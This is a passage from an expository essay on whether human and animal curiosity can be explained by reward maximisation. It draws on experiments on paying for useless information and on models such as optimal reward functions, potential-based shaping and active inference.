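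The last three states were goals worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Participants knew these values and had seen pictures of the goals, but they didn't know how to reach the goals. They had to reach a goal five times and earned its value each time. In practice the path always ended at the same goal, since the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million. The experimenters randomly chose the value of that goal for each participant. Of the 57 people analysed, 21 found the 2-franc goal, 19 the 3-franc goal and 17 the 4-franc goal.

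After the first episode, a participant could return to the goal she had found or look for a better one. If she had found the 2-franc goal, she had good reason to look, because finding the 4-franc goal in the second episode and returning to it from then on would earn her 18 francs in total instead of 10. The 3-franc group could also gain by searching, though less. People who already had the 4-franc goal had no money to gain, so only their behaviour can show exploration without a monetary motive.

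Participants responded to the money: the less their goal was worth, the longer they searched in episodes 2 to 5, and the larger the share of that time they spent in the random part. But two results are hard to explain by money alone. First, the 2-franc group searched for about as long in the fifth episode as in the second. A reward maximiser's search should have become shorter, because several searches had already failed and finding the 4-franc goal in the last episode would have added only 2 francs. Second, some people in the 4-franc group still went to the random part.

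The 2-franc group had some reason to persist. Someone who jumps at random among 50 pictures needs about 225 jumps on average to see them all, and the participants didn't know how many there were. They could suspect that a better goal lay beyond a picture they hadn't yet seen. Searching also took only time and effort, because their pay didn't depend on the number of clicks.

The analysis may understate how much the 4-franc group explored. Modirshanechi and colleagues excluded three of its members, and one person from the 3-franc group, for making more than three times their group's average number of clicks in the last four episodes. They attributed the extra clicks to inattention, but some of these people may have been unusually keen explorers.

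#### Did they know the way back?

People might also have wandered into the random part because they had forgotten how to reach the goal. To check, the experimenters asked participants at the end to draw the connections between the pictures on a sheet. At least 75% of participants correctly drew each link on the way from the traps to the last picture before the goal, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole route.

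The sheet also included one picture from the random part and one that had never appeared in the task. About 28% of participants linked the random picture to the fourth picture on the path, and nobody linked the unused picture to it. Half of those who drew the correct link had never made that jump, so they must have worked out how the random part was connected. The maps are good evidence that most people had learned the layout, which makes poor learning an unlikely explanation for the group as a whole. However, participants drew them after the fifth episode, and some may have been less sure of the way in the second. A person can also remember the order of the pictures without remembering which disk to click.

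#### What were they looking for?

Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four learning models to the choices of two-thirds of the participants and tested them on the rest. All four models counted money as a reward, and three also counted novelty, surprise or information gain. The novelty model predicted the choices best, both overall and within each of the three groups, and the information-gain model came second. The novelty model predicted over 40% of individual clicks in the first episode and over 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% by chance.

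The fourth model had no intrinsic reward and explored only because it started with high estimates of how much money each action would bring. This optimism is simpler than the full Bayes-adaptive planning in the reward-only account, so the model's poor fit doesn't rule out a more sophisticated reward maximiser. The models with an intrinsic reward had 27 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe them as summaries of the data more than as theories of how people think. The behaviour of the 4-franc group is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on any of the models.

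### Staying where there is something to learn

People don't always choose the least predictable option. Poli and colleagues had 55 students play a guessing game with no reward for correct guesses. Three cartoon characters took turns hiding behind a hedge, and the students clicked where they thought the current one would reappear. They could switch to another character at any time. One character's position varied widely around a fairly stable average. Another stayed close to its average, but the average often moved. The third was in between.

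Poli and colleagues measured learning progress as the fall in a player's prediction error from one guess to the next. If one guess is 12 cm off and the next is 7 cm off, her learning progress is 5 cm. Learning progress fades once the player has learned all she can, and it averages zero for pure noise, so seeking it should protect her from the noisy-television problem.

Players were more likely to stay with a character while their guesses were improving. A one-standard-deviation increase in this learning progress made them about 12% less likely to leave. When they did leave, they tended to choose the character that was newer to them or offered more expected progress. A one-standard-deviation advantage in novelty multiplied the odds of a choice by 2.4, compared with 1.3 for expected progress, but the effect of novelty weakened as the game went on. Players' guesses did not improve for the noisiest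 character, which they liked least.

This seems to conflict with Modirshanechi and colleagues' task, in which participants were drawn to the random part. The difference may be that the random part kept producing different pictures, whereas the noisy character was unpredictable but offered little novelty, since it was always the same character in a different place.

Earlier evidence on learning progress was mixed. Baranes and colleagues found that adults' choices among 64 games depended on difficulty and novelty but not on how much the adults said they had improved. Poli and colleagues instead calculated progress from participants' guesses, which avoids relying on people's judgement of their own improvement.

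The players gave up no money, so the experiment can't show how highly they valued learning. They may have given up some time. The game ended once any character had hidden 35 times, so a player who stayed with one character would have finished after 35 rounds, while the average player took 74. But players may not have known this rule, and Poli and colleagues excluded four people who never switched.

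### Why useless news is worth nothing

When someone explores an unknown place, a defender of the reward-only account can usually suggest something useful that the explorer might have hoped to find. This reply is much harder to make when someone seeks news about an outcome that is already settled.

Suppose a woman has a lottery ticket that pays 20 cents with probability 1/2, and she can learn the result now or in a minute. The ticket is worth 10 cents on average. Good news would raise her expected payoff to 20 cents and bad news would lower it to 0, but the average is still 10 cents, so learning the result early has no monetary value.

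Now suppose that after hearing the news she can exchange the ticket for a sure 8 cents. She keeps it after good news and exchanges it after bad news, for an average of 14 cents. Without the news she would keep the ticket and expect 10, so the news is now worth 4 cents. In general,

value of information = average of the best expected reward after the news − best expected reward without it.

If news can't change what a reward maximiser does, her expected reward after hearing it, averaged over everything she might hear, equals her expected reward before. The news is therefore worth nothing to her, and she should not pay even one cent for it if she understands this. Greater patience or a different prior could explain many odd choices in a bandit problem, but neither would give this news any value.

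### People who pay to know sooner

In Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, people paid for early information about a result they knew they could not affect. On each trial they had an even chance of winning 20 cents and waited 18 seconds for the result. During the wait, five cards turned over one at a time. Participants could choose a set of cards that revealed the result, with mostly black cards for a win and mostly red for a loss, or a set whose colours were unrelated to it. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the experimenters took only from winnings, so a price of 5 cents reduced the expected payoff from 10 cents to 7.5.

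The 40 participants in the first experiment chose the informative cards on 44% of trials and gave up 2.9% of their available winnings. They chose these cards much more often than not when the cards were free and less often as the price rose, but some still paid 5 cents. Their preference didn't fade over the session, though it might have if they had only been checking whether the cards could help them win. In a second experiment, another 40 people gave up 2.8% and chose the informative cards slightly more often when the cards turned over faster.

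Someone who makes occasional mistakes will sometimes pay for information they don't want. Bennett and colleagues therefore compared a model of an error-prone reward maximiser with a model of one who also dislikes every moment of uncertainty. The second model fitted better for 37 of the 40 participants in the first experiment. It also fitted better overall when the researchers left out the trials with free information. They point out that it is impossible to tell from the choices whether people disliked uncertainty or enjoyed information, because a penalty for uncertainty is mathematically equivalent to a bonus for information.

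The average participant gave up only 2.9% of their winnings, or roughly 27 cents in an hour. In *When knowledge hurts* (2023), participants accepted even high levels of physical pain on nearly half of the trials to learn the result of a coin-flip lottery immediately. They wanted the information more when the expected reward was larger or the two possible rewards were further apart, although it was useless in every case. *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress* (2023) reports that people will also make a physical effort to get such information.

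### Monkeys that want to know, and pigeons that go hungry

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, let two macaques choose whether to learn early how much water they were about to get. On each trial, a monkey chose one of two coloured targets by looking at it. A few seconds later it received a large or small amount of water, with equal probability whichever target it chose. One colour brought up a symbol that showed which amount was coming, and the other brought up a meaningless symbol. Each monkey made more than 100 choices a day on average. One chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other almost always.

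Advance information might make the water more enjoyable by letting a monkey prepare to drink. To control for this, another version of the task always showed an informative symbol well before the water, and the monkey chose only whether to also get the information immediately. Both monkeys still preferred to know immediately, and when the experimenters swapped the colours' meanings, the monkeys began choosing the other colour. Many of the dopamine neurons that responded to signs of more water also responded to signs that information was coming.

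The monkeys did not give up any water to get the information. A reward maximiser would be indifferent between the colours, so the account allows either choice but can't explain why the monkeys consistently preferred one.

Pigeons sometimes give up food to find out early whether food is coming. *On the value of advanced information about delayed rewards* (2024) describes the standard task, in which a hungry pigeon chooses between two options. The informative option gives food on 20% of trials, and a signal shows beforehand whether food is coming. The other option gives food on 50% of trials, but its signal is meaningless. Pigeons, starlings, rats, macaques and human gamblers have all preferred the informative option in some experiments of this kind.

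*Gambling-like behavior in pigeons* (2017) compared birds' choices with and without such signals. Without the signals, the birds generally preferred the option that gave more food. With them, the birds earned about 51 food rewards on average over the last five sessions, compared with about 92 without. That is a loss of about 45%, far more than the 3% of winnings that Bennett and colleagues' participants gave up.

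However, the pigeons may not have wanted information. According to *Inhibition and paradoxical choice* (2023), in most explanations the birds ignore the signal for no food. A bird that learned only from the other signals would associate the informative option with food every time and the alternative with food half the time. Its preference for the informative option would then come from a mistake about food, not from curiosity. *To know or not to know?* (2024) sets out the rival interpretation, in which information is itself a reward, and notes that people and monkeys want it more when they are more uncertain.

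Another experiment suggests that pigeons' interest in early information is limited. In *Hungry pigeons prefer sooner rare food over later likely food* (2024), the birds preferred a shorter wait for food to either earlier information or a higher chance of food, and had no clear preference between the other two.

### When people would rather not know

People sometimes avoid information as well. *Inefficient prioritization of task-relevant attributes during instrumental information demand* (2023) describes two motives for seeking news that people cannot use. They want to resolve uncertainty early, and they want to see signs of good outcomes but not of bad ones. These motives conflict when the news is likely to be bad.

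A reward maximiser has no reason to avoid free information. She can always ignore it, so its value in the formula above can be zero but never negative. If the woman with the lottery ticket could exchange it for 8 cents but refused to hear the free news first, she would give up 4 cents on average.

Seeking useless news and avoiding it both make sense if beliefs themselves feel good or bad. Suppose a woman holds a ticket with an even chance of winning. Being sure of a win feels as good to her as receiving 10 cents, and being sure of a loss feels like nothing, so the news is worth 5 cents to her on average. If waiting in uncertainty feels worth only 3 cents, she should pay up to 2 cents to know. If she enjoys hoping, and waiting feels worth 6 cents, she should pay up to 1 cent not to know. *The value of what's to come* (2020) connects people's liking for advance information with the pleasure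 of looking forward to a reward. Such feelings count as intrinsic rewards, because the ticket pays the same amount whatever she knows while she waits.

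## Whether reward can account for the exceptions

Some people pay to learn lottery results they can't use, and some keep exploring when there is no more money to find. Neither behaviour raises expected extrinsic reward within the task. A defender of the reward-only account can still look outside the task for a reward-maximising explanation.

### Beliefs and habits from outside the laboratory

A participant may choose well given what she believes about the task, even if that belief is wrong. Zhang, Lee and Munro, for example, suggested that people keep sampling worse arms in long experiments because they suspect that the arms change. Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019) give the reasoning in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, a study of artificial agents that predict many drifting quantities. They recommend taking every action periodically to check that old estimates still hold. Their agents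 receive no external reward, so they lose none by checking.

Checking an option can be worthwhile even when it means giving up some immediate reward. Suppose a diner's favourite restaurant is worth 0.6 a dinner and one she rejected was worth 0.2. Each day there is a 1% chance that the rejected restaurant gets a new cook, whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and one visit reveals that quality. If 100 dinners will follow the visit, then after five days going back is better than never returning. If only ten will follow, going back becomes better after about 45 days.

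A belief that the arms' payoffs change over time could explain much of the extra switching in bandit experiments. It would be a poor explanation if participants said that the payoffs were stable, bet money on it, and still went back to the worse arms.

The horizon may also be longer than the experimenter intends. Zhou and Bornstein (2024) describe the value of seeking information in terms of its effects on planning horizons. Someone who expects to meet a similar slot machine again has a reason to try it on the last pull of a game. If this explanation is right, her interest should disappear when she knows that the machine's payoffs were invented for one game and that she will never see it again.

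Neither belief explains why people pay for useless news. Reward could explain it only if participants doubted that the news was useless. In the experiment by Bennett and colleagues, a price of 5 cents lowered the average value of a ticket by 2.5 cents. Suppose a participant suspects she can exchange the ticket for 8 cents after hearing the news. If she can, the news is worth 4 cents, as calculated earlier. She should therefore pay the 5-cent price only if she thinks the exchange is at least 62.5% likely, and a 1-cent price only if she thinks it is at least 12.5% likely.

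She should also learn from experience. If she starts with a uniform prior over how often the offer comes, seven trials without one reduce her estimate to 1/9, and she should no longer pay even 1 cent. But the participants' preference for informative cards did not fade over the session.

People may look for results in the laboratory out of habit, because looking usually leads to reward elsewhere, even after they understand that it doesn't in the experiment. But someone who acts from such a habit isn't maximising expected reward in the task. A defender of the reward account then has to explain why people have the habit and why they don't override it.

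### Rewards that evolution selected

One explanation is that evolution gave animals an internal reward for exploring because exploration helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a search problem. Take an agent that learns from rewards, a range of environments it might be born into, and a measure of fitness F(h) that depends on its whole life history h. The optimal reward function is

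r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)],

where the average is over environments and over the lives the agent would lead in them if it learned from r. The agent tries to obtain r and never sees F.

In their first simulation, an agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness counted only the steps on which the agent was not hungry, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions. Every function that outperformed the best hunger-only reward also penalised thirst. The best penalty was small, because agents penalised heavily for thirst drank too often and ate too little.

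The second simulation produced something more like curiosity. Two boxes stood in corners that varied between environments. To eat, the agent had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so opening even an empty box reduced the penalty. Agents with this reward learned where the boxes were and how to open them, so they could exploit the food as soon as it appeared. Agents whose reward depended only on eating had to learn this after the food arrived. During the first half of its life, an agent with the best reward function would appear to play with empty boxes for no external payoff.

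In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues added a third simulation in which an agent searched three dead-end corridors for a worm. When it ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other corridors. The agent could see a worm only when it was on the worm's square. Its reward was a weighted sum of eating and a novelty term, 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place.

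| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No reward, so random movement | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With the best reward function, the agent got almost seven times as much reward for repeating an action it had not taken for a long time as for eating a worm, and it ate far more as a result.

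#### Why the agent needed curiosity

The agent rewarded only for eating did badly because it planned from a faulty model. It treated its current observation as a complete description of the world and ignored where it had already looked, so it got stuck expecting food in the wrong places. If the corridors join at their left ends, an agent that remembered which ones it had checked could eat about 1,150 worms with no reward for exploring. The novelty reward partly made up for the missing memory.

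If an agent has the right prior over environments and can calculate the Bayes-optimal policy, no reward function can give it higher expected fitness than fitness itself. Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument by Samuelson and Swinkels, who say that evolution has a reason to make intermediate activities such as eating attractive only because animals don't fully understand the world. The evolutionary argument therefore explains curiosity as an advantage only to animals that learn or plan imperfectly.

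The argument also makes natural selection, rather than the individual, the maximiser of reward. In the simulations, a search process selected reward functions by how much food the agents obtained, while the agents themselves pursued novelty or open boxes. If animals are like this, extrinsic reward explains why they value exploration, but an individual animal may still explore when it expects to gain nothing, which the reward-only account rules out.

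Singh and colleagues see no sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. Both food and play matter to evolution only because they tend to lead to reproductive success, food more directly. An experimenter can still distinguish the food she delivers from the view through a window, and measure how much of one an animal gives up for the other.

#### Inherited or learned

Singh and colleagues review evidence against the idea that animals learn to like exploring because it has often led to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn the connection. A learned reward also loses its effect unless the thing it predicts keeps following it, whereas the chance to explore continues to motivate animals even when no food follows. Rats will even cross an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar space. If curiosity disappeared whenever exploring stopped leading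 to food, that would be evidence that it is learned rather than inherited.

The claim that curiosity raised fitness is harder to test, because nobody can rerun ancestral environments. A researcher can instead specify an environment and an agent's limitations, calculate which reward should evolve, and compare populations in different conditions. The answer may not be obvious in advance. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) reports simulations in which too much food stopped evolution, while scarcer food that moved from time to time led to smaller rewards for movement. A result like this doesn't support an account that could have explained the opposite result equally well after the fact.

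### Curiosity as a substitute for calculation

Even a person who wants only extrinsic reward may need a shortcut, because exact planning in a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process is usually impossible. Lidayan and colleagues treat added rewards, such as those for novelty and learning, as corrections to an agent's faulty estimates of value. They show that an agent's expected loss relative to the Bayes-optimal policy is the discounted sum of the value it loses at each step by choosing the wrong action. An added reward helps if it raises the agent's estimates of the better actions relative to the others.

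Learning algorithms commonly leave out the value of information, and a reward for visiting new places can partly make up for this. Other added rewards, such as a reward for being near a goal or a penalty for unpredictable surroundings, correct an agent's mistakes about physical situations. These corrections can do harm in the wrong environment. An agent that avoids surprise may stare at a wall in a harmless building, though it may be safer among hazards.

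#### An added reward that a perfect planner ignores

Lidayan and colleagues also asked when an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Let φ(h) be a number, called a potential, that expresses how desirable it is to have reached history h. The added reward after step t is

F(h_t) = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1}),

where γ is the discount factor. They proved that this form is both necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that, whatever the decision problem, a policy that is optimal with the added reward is also Bayes-optimal without it.

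Suppose φ is the number of places the agent has visited, γ is 0.9 and the agent starts with a count of 0. When it enters its first new place, it receives 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. If it finds no more new places, it receives 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 on every later step. The discounted total of those penalties is −0.9, which exactly cancels the first reward. More generally, each value of φ after the first is added once and subtracted once, so over an endless run with bounded φ, the discounted total depends only on where the agent started.

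A perfect planner anticipates the later penalties, so the added reward doesn't affect its choices. A short-sighted agent responds to the initial reward of 0.9 and may go somewhere useful that it would otherwise have ignored. By contrast, later penalties would never cancel an ordinary bonus of 1 for each new place, so even a perfect planner would give up other reward to collect it.

Curiosity of this form could not make a perfect planner give up reward for useless information. People who do so either have this form of curiosity but fail to count the later penalties, or have a different form that changes what they are trying to achieve.

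#### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns optimal policies and doesn't guarantee that an agent will find one. Lidayan and colleagues tested added rewards in Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car in a valley must first climb the opposite slope to gain enough speed to reach the goal. Rewarding the car's distance from the bottom produced a policy that avoided the goal to keep collecting the added reward. Using the same distance as a potential removed that incentive but didn't help the agent learn. The agent learned faster when the potential was the greatest distance the car had reached so far, which doesn't penalise the car for rolling back.

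A second theorem covers ordinary training, in which an algorithm gradually improves a policy for one environment. If the potential is bounded and never falls during training, a policy that is best with the added reward will eventually be almost the best without it, though this could take longer than an animal's life.

Singh and colleagues regard this neutrality as a weakness in other circumstances. They point out that the older form of the method, in which the potential depends only on the current state, loses its influence as the agent learns. The agent in the corridors needed to keep exploring all its life because its model never improved enough, so it would have stayed stuck under a reward that didn't change its best policy.

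The shortcut explanation works best when the value of information is hard to calculate. In the lottery task it is easy, since anyone who understands that she can't act on the news can see that it won't earn her more money. A defender of the explanation has to say that curiosity operates automatically even in easy cases. One test would be to make it more obvious that the news is useless, or to give people practice at judging whether it is useful. If they still paid as much for it, the difficulty of the calculation would probably not explain their individual choices, though it might still explain why the desire for information evolved.

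### When novelty should be attractive

If curiosity stands in for a calculation of usefulness, it should change when different things become useful. Dubey and Griffiths proposed in *A rational analysis of curiosity* (2017) that people are curious about whatever would best help them respond correctly in the future. They developed the idea further in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity* (2020).

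Their agent faces many stimuli, some of which it will meet again. It earns a reward for responding correctly when it does, but it can't learn about everything, so it should study whatever adds most to the value of its knowledge. That gain depends on both how much it would learn about a stimulus and how likely it is to meet that stimulus again.

An example shows why the second factor matters. Suppose an agent is certain to respond wrongly to a new stimulus, and each encounter removes 40% of the remaining chance of error. The table gives the expected future reward from one more encounter in two environments. In the first, the agent has a 10% chance of needing each stimulus again. In the second, that chance is 10% times the number of past encounters.

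| Past encounters | Rise in the chance of a correct response | Gain if all stimuli are equally likely to return | Gain if familiar stimuli are more likely to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 0.144 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 0.086 | 0.009 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.052 | 0.005 | 0.021 |

In the first environment, the agent should prefer a completely new stimulus. In the second, it should prefer one it has encountered twice, because it probably won't need a new one and already knows the most familiar ones fairly well.

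Dubey and Griffiths use this dependence on the environment to reconcile two groups of findings. Children play longer with new toys than familiar ones, which suggests that novelty attracts them. But adults are most curious about trivia questions when they are moderately confident of the answer, and they spend most time on moderately difficult tasks. Dubey and Griffiths report that their own experiments confirmed this dependence. A preference for the same level of familiarity, however often things recurred, would have counted against the theory.

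This is good evidence that curiosity responds to usefulness, but it doesn't show that people consciously seek future reward. Dubey and Griffiths take no position on whether the motivation is intrinsic or extrinsic. Their theory has difficulty explaining why participants want news about a single lottery ticket, because they will never need to answer a question about that ticket again.

### Information as a goal in itself

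Other researchers don't try to derive the value of information from reward. Peterson and Verstynen (2019), in *A way around the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, give exploration and exploitation separate objectives. If r_t is the reward at step t and e_t is the value of the information gained then, the two objectives are to maximise

E[Σ r_t] and E[Σ e_t].

The value of information, e_t, doesn't depend on whether the information will later bring reward. Peterson and Verstynen offer five axioms for measuring it and suppose that the only exploration an animal needs is the kind that builds its model of the world. Gaining reward and gaining information compete for control of behaviour, and a simple, deterministic rule that always picks the best current option is supposed to serve both objectives.

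A later version, *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma* (2022), was an unreviewed preprint. Its title overstates what separating information from reward achieves. A diner who can eat at only one restaurant tonight still enjoys her meal less if she tries a worse one. Counting information as a separate gain may make her choice worthwhile by her own standards, but it doesn't restore the extrinsic reward she lost.

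#### Active inference

In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, an agent chooses policies that minimise a quantity called expected free energy. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, define it for a policy π as

G(π) = E_Q[ln Q(s | π) − ln P(o, s)].

Here s is a hidden state of the world, o is an observable outcome and Q stands for the agent's predictions if it follows π. P is a model in which the outcomes that the agent prefers have high probability. If the agent updates its beliefs correctly, the formula becomes

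G(π) = −E_Q[ln P(o)] − expected information gain about s.

An agent therefore lowers G by obtaining preferred outcomes or by learning about hidden states. To compare this with reward, suppose the preferred probability of an outcome is proportional to e^(r(o)/T), where r(o) is its reward and T is a positive number. Minimising G is then the same as maximising

expected reward + T × expected information gain.

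Suppose an agent could learn at a glance which of two equally likely possibilities is true, and neither affects any reward. It would gain ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information. If T is 1 cent per nat, the agent should pay up to 0.69 cents for the glance. This amount approaches zero as T does. Friston and colleagues likewise say that their planning method reproduces Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning in what they call the zero-temperature limit.

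#### Where the predictions agree and differ

Friston and colleagues illustrate their theory with a game that has three arms. Either the left or the right arm brings gains and the other brings losses, and a player who chooses one can't switch to the other. The middle arm gives no reward but shows which arm brings gains. They say the game confounds agents based on Bayesian decision theory, because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff.

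An agent that maximises expected reward has reason to seek information first if it can base later moves on what it learns. Suppose the good arm gives a reward of 1, the bad arm gives −1, the middle arm shows which is which, and the agent has two moves. Starting with the left or right arm has an expected total of 0, but looking at the middle arm and then choosing the good one gives 1. A Bayes-optimal agent plans to use what it learns, so it starts in the middle, as a curious agent would. To distinguish reward maximisation from curiosity, an experimenter needs information that is useless or that takes more reward to obtain than it can bring.

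| Choice | Bayes-optimal reward maximiser | Agent that also values information |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the middle arm before committing | Yes | Yes |
| Take a free look at a useless fact | Indifferent | Yes |
| Pay for a useless fact | No | Yes, if the price is low enough |
| Try a worse-looking uncertain arm on the last pull | No | Yes, if the information is worth more than the lost reward |

The last three rows fit a good deal of human behaviour, but an information term doesn't explain all of it. The woman with the lottery ticket gains 0.69 nats whether she hears the result now or in a minute, so an agent that adds up information over the whole wait should pay nothing to hear it sooner. To explain why people pay, the theory also needs impatience for information, or a penalty for each moment of uncertainty like the one in Bennett and colleagues' better-fitting model.

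Exploration can be a goal even when there is nothing to learn. Grytskyy, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote (2023), in *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization*, study an agent that receives

r(s, a) − α log π(a | s) − β log p(s).

The second term rewards actions the agent rarely takes in a state, and the third rewards rarely visited states. If α or β is above zero, the agent may keep varying its behaviour even in an environment it knows completely, whereas a Bayes-optimal reward maximiser would have no reason to.

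### Whether the reward-only account can fail

Friston and colleagues remark that Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning allows "arbitrary reward functions". This leads to a serious objection, because every behaviour is optimal under some reward function. If a woman taps the table three times before every choice, a theorist can say that each tap gives her a reward of 1 and that she is maximising reward. If the theorist may choose the function after seeing the behaviour, the account can't be wrong, and so it explains nothing. The same objection applies to active inference if a theorist chooses the agent's preferences to fit what it did.

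The reward-only account avoids this problem because its reward is extrinsic and the experimenter sets it in advance. If participants earn 20 cents for a win, the theorist can't add a reward for knowing the result early. The theorist still has some freedom in choosing the prior, but experimenters can limit it by explaining the odds, asking participants what they believe, or estimating beliefs from one set of choices and using those beliefs to predict another set.

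Some of the reward-only account's predictions hold for every prior. One is that a reward maximiser will never pay for news she knows she can't use. Bennett and colleagues' participants did pay for such news, which is evidence that reward alone doesn't fully explain what people do. If they had taken the news only when it was free, their behaviour would have been consistent with the account.

A reward fitted afterwards can also be tested, if the researcher then leaves it unchanged. Suppose she estimates from one task that a person values an unfamiliar picture at 4 cents more than a familiar one. She can use that figure to predict how much the person will give up for unfamiliar pictures in a new task. If the prediction succeeds, she has evidence that the person values novelty. She may still describe the person as maximising total reward, but the total now includes an intrinsic reward of 4 cents,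 so the result supports the rival explanation.
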